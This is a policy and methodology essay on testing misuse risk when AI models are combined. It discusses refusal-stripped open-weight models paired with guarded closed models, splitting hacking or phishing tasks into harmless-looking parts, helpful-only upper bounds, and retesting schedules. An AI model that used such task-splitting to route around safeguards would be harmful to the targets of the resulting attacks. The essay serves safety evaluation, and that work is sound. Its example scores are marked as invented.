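If a model can do serious harm alone once someone has removed its refusals, it stays dangerous whatever other models exist. Testing GLM-5.3 by itself was enough to show that it could write attack code. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, because it shows only that attackers can't do the harm using only this model, and few attackers are that limited.

Single-model tests also help to predict what a model could contribute to a combination, though the most useful tests may not look like safety tests. A strong model's scores on harmless programming, chemistry or accounting tasks are a better guide to how useful it would be to another model than its refusal rate is.

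### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on a second model. Its main example is phishing. An attacker may email an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open a link. Nothing in the email is malicious, because the harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Stopping a model from writing phishing emails would therefore require stopping it from writing emails at all.

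They make a similar point about disinformation. A model that refuses to write anything false can still summarise real news stories accurately, and a propagandist can add misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally listed fake sexual images of real adults as another exception, but corrected themselves after a reader objected. A model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented, so it has to refuse all such images or none. Many developers refuse them all, because losing AI-generated nudes matters much less than losing AI-written emails. The correction improves the argument because it shows that a refusal can be worthwhile even when the model can't judge the user's purpose.

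The argument is convincing about intent but less helpful for a release decision, which depends on how much harm a model makes possible. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can misuse any model. That is true both of a model that writes passable emails and of one that finds new flaws in web browsers, and telling them apart requires a capability test.

They write that testing and aligning models isn't useless, and two of their four recommendations, assessing marginal risk and using attack exercises as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, depend on capability tests. Refusal tests are also necessary, because an attacker has no reason to split up a task if a closed model will do all of it.

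The other two recommendations are to put most defences outside the model, as email scanners are, and to have third parties lead the testing. The reason for third-party testing is that, as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, the developer is better off not finding out about misuse. This applies strongly to combinations, because a developer can train its model to stop giving out dangerous information but has no such fix when the model's harmless help completes somebody else's attack. A developer that found such a use would then be releasing the model knowing it could be used that way.

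### The helpful-only shortcut

In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues tried to cover combinations without running any, by using a helpful-only o3 as the upper limit. A version that refuses nothing can work on the whole task instead of supplying pieces for a weaker model to assemble, so it should do at least as well:

$$v(\text{weak} + \text{guarded strong}) \le v(\text{helpful-only strong})$$

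If this always held, one test could replace dozens. It probably does hold for most questions that test knowledge. Brown and colleagues found that splitting a biology question into parts lowered accuracy when the strong model was willing to answer the whole question.

This limit holds only if the weak model has no knowledge or tools that the strong one lacks, both arrangements get the same number of attempts, and the training that removed the refusals hasn't damaged the strong model. An open-weight model fine-tuned on specialist data could easily break the limit, because it would add knowledge that the closed model lacks.

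A safer limit keeps the weak model in the test:

$$v(\text{weak} + \text{guarded strong}) \le v(\text{weak} + \text{helpful-only strong})$$

The helpful-only version can give every harmless answer that the guarded version gives, so an attacker with a good plan can do at least as well with it. Testing with the helpful-only version requires running the combination, which OpenAI's shortcut avoids. But the tester doesn't have to find ways to disguise the requests, which saves work and leaves fewer dangerous instructions behind.

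When Brown and colleagues had gpt-oss direct GPT-5.2 turn by turn, the pair solved more hacking exercises than GPT-5.2 did alone. This suggests that a strong model's score on whole tasks isn't an upper limit on what another model can achieve by using it for parts of them. However, the ordinary GPT-5.2 may have refused some exercises, and a helpful-only version might have matched the pair.

Harmless tasks remove that doubt, because the models have no reason to refuse them. In *Delegent* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 leads each task and hands searching and other tool-heavy work to a small model, which returns a short report with its answer, evidence and confidence. Opus solved slightly more tasks with this helper than alone. Even without having any knowledge that Opus lacks, the helper may improve results just by keeping pages of tool output out of Opus's prompt.

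*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment in which the success rate was almost exactly at the limit. A small model searched the code and larger models made the repairs. Together they solved 159 of 266 programming tasks, against 158 for the best single model. The combination cost about a fifth as much per solved task, so an attacker with a fixed budget could attempt far more, and limiting the success rate would not limit the amount of harm. Combining models doesn't always save money, though. When a leading model wrote the specifications and a local model did the programming, *Beyond Benchmarks* found no reduction in the leading model's cost per success.

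Developers should treat the helpful-only score as an estimate with a margin of error. If the score is far below the level that would worry them, the few points that other models or tools might add don't matter, but if it is just below, they should test those combinations.

### Better together, or just more attempts

Even if all these scores are accurate, the second model may not have caused the gain, because a pair often gets more attempts, a larger budget and a better scaffold than the single model it is compared with.

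*MS-Eval* (2026) provides good evidence for this objection. It tested eight leading models on harmless work with many software tools and traced the gains from delegation to better solutions by individual agents, shorter prompts and parallel work, "rather than delegation for its own sake". Delegation helped most of the open models but made the closed models more expensive and less accurate, so a scaffold that suits one model can make another perform worse.

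A larger budget alone can raise a model's score. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 12.3 percentage points when its budget went from $1 to $50 per task, and 11.2 of those points came between $1 and $5. If a tester gave a single model $1 and a pair of models $5, the pair could score about 11 points higher even if the second model did nothing. Frequent delegation didn't guarantee a better score either. Claude Fable 5 started helper agents in 89% of its runs in one scaffold, but its score there was within a point of its score in another.

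*DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, together matched the closed Claude Opus 4.7 on ten hacking scenarios, and attributes this to the pair's different approaches to the scenarios. Each model had 5 or 25 million tokens per scenario when tested alone, while the pair had 10 or 50 million. The paper's explanation is plausible, but GLM-5.1 alone might also have solved more scenarios with twice the tokens.

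A developer testing a pair of models to decide whether to release one of them needs to know why the pair succeeds. If the success comes only from extra attempts, an attacker could have bought those without the new model. A hospital using the same test to prepare for attacks mainly needs to know how often the pair succeeds.

### Testing a combination

A test that answers the objection needs more runs than most published ones:

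1. Choose partner models and tools that an attacker could have on a stated date.
2. Fix a budget per task that is the same for every arrangement, and large enough that spending more adds little.
3. Run each model alone.
4. Run the combination.
5. Run the same scaffold with one model in every role, once for each model.
6. Report the difference between the combination and the best of the other arrangements, with its margin of error.

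*DecisionBench* (2026), a test of delegation on harmless work, is a useful template for the first two steps. The lead model can call partner models up to ten times per task, and each partner receives only its piece of the work. The list of partners, fixed on 29 April 2026, has eleven models from seven developers.

With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved, in percent |
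|---|---|
| Uncensored open-weight model alone | 20 |
| Closed model alone, with safeguards | 10 |
| Scaffold with the open-weight model in every role | 30 |
| Scaffold with the closed model in every role | 25 |
| Scaffold with both models | 45 |

The combination beats the better single model by 25 points, of which 10 come from the scaffold and 15 from combining the models. The 2024 experiments included a control like this.

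The number of tasks matters as much as the controls. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two success rates near $p$, each arrangement needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

independent attempts. With $p$ at 50%, that is about 170 for a difference of 15 points and nearly 1,600 for one of 5 points. Running the same tasks in every arrangement reduces the number somewhat, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. The turn-by-turn experiment with gpt-oss and GPT-5.2 had only 36 per arrangement.

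### Forty-five pairs

Ten models make

$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

pairs. If it matters which model directs the other, there are 90 arrangements, and with three sets of tools there are 270. Groups of three models would add another 120 combinations before anyone chose roles or tools.

Running automated hacking tests on all 45 pairs would be expensive but not unreasonable. At the $17 per task that the Japanese institute estimated for GLM-5.3, running 170 tasks per pair would cost about $130,000 in total. The controls and a more expensive closed model would add to that.

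*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists attack exercises by experts and trials with human participants as two other main methods for testing misuse. Neither method could cover 45 pairs. The laboratory trial described earlier had 77 people in the group with AI, so groups of that size for all 45 pairs would require about 3,500 people in total. Testers would have to save these methods for the one or two pairs that looked most dangerous in automated tests.

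Developers could, however, share the work of testing all 45 pairs. If nine models are already available, a tenth adds only nine new pairs, so a rule could require each developer to test its new model with the existing ones. The rule would fail whenever a developer ignored it.

Even nine pairs may be more than necessary. Drug companies mainly test a new drug with drugs likely to interact with it, such as those that affect how the body breaks it down. Model developers could similarly use results they already have to choose which pairs to test.

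Room for improvement is the easiest thing to check. A strong model can add little to a partner that already solves most of the tasks. GLM-5 alone solved 90% of one set of exercises, so a partner could have raised the score on that set by at most 10 percentage points.

A tester can also use existing records of which tasks each model solved to work out how much an attacker would gain by trying both. This requires no new tests, but it finds only pairs in which one model solves tasks that the other fails. It would have missed the combination of Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus, because each failed at nearly every task alone.

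Testing a model only with the strongest partner can miss a more dangerous combination. On the hacking scripts from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku reached 13.1% with examples from the stronger Claude 3 Opus, but Jones and colleagues report 17.7% when the open-weight Mixtral worked from Haiku's examples. The difference could be chance, but someone assessing Haiku would have had no reason to assume that Opus was its most dangerous partner.

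The type of attacker narrows the choice further. For an ordinary user, a realistic set is an uncensored downloaded model, one paid account and a web browser. For a well-funded group, it could include a model the group has fine-tuned. I would also add one pair chosen at random. If it does better than the carefully chosen pairs, the method of choosing needs improvement.

### When a result expires

A combination test measures the models available on one date, and in 2026 the results went out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on ExploitBench in June. CAISI then found that Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32%, about 1.5 times GLM-5.2's score, and GLM-5.3 nearly doubled that 32% in August. If a closed provider had tested its model with GLM-5.2 in June, the result would have been obsolete within weeks.

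Jones and colleagues conclude that developers have to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in use, because each new system creates many new combinations. Tse and colleagues list more specific reasons to retest: a material change in the training data, later training methods, architecture, tools and agent abilities, or form of release. These are all changes to the developer's own model, so the release of another system that could be combined with it wouldn't lead to a retest. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodically reviewing whether rising capabilities have changed the right threshold for release, which might account for some of these new combinations.

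| When to retest | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes its own model or tools | New abilities in that model | Ignores new partners |
| Any new model comes out | Almost every new combination | Far too many tests |
| Every six months | Gradual change | Can be months late |
| A new model solves tasks that no earlier partner could | The likeliest new dangers | Misses partners that help without being stronger |

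The last trigger seems the most useful for the effort involved, because testers can apply it using single-model scores that somebody will publish anyway. It should be combined with the first, since a model that gains a browser or a better scaffold may need retesting even if nothing else has changed. A fixed date is still useful as a backstop. Closed models also need a check when their refusals change.

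Because nobody can recall an open-weight model, retesting one is mainly useful to defenders and to whoever plans the next release.

### What developers and governments tested

Even the gpt-oss study, among the most thorough public assessments of an open-weight model, included no mixed run. In the *gpt-oss model card*, OpenAI acknowledges that a model card has a narrow scope. It uses that term rather than "system card" because people will use the models in many different systems, and some of those people will have to add their own safeguards.

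Most developers published less than that. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since described such tests for its Inkling models. So even the worst-case result for one model alone, which any test of a pair would need, is usually missing.

Government evaluators mostly compared models with one another. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, and AISI compared open-weight and closed models' hacking abilities. Neither appears to have published a test of an open-weight model and a closed model working together. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 alone.

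The published tests of mixed models in 2025 and 2026 came mainly from universities and independent researchers. These testers had to use the versions of closed models that customers get, so they couldn't measure the safer of the two upper limits, which requires a helpful-only version. A developer has that version of its own model but not of its rivals' models. Government testers may be in the best position to measure this limit, since CAISI has already run several companies' closed models with the providers' filters switched off. They also have no product to release, which partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about incentives.

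A staged release would give them time. The two-week delay that Axios reported for GLM-5.3's weights is long enough to run automated tests on a few well-chosen pairs while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights, but it is too short for a trial with human participants.
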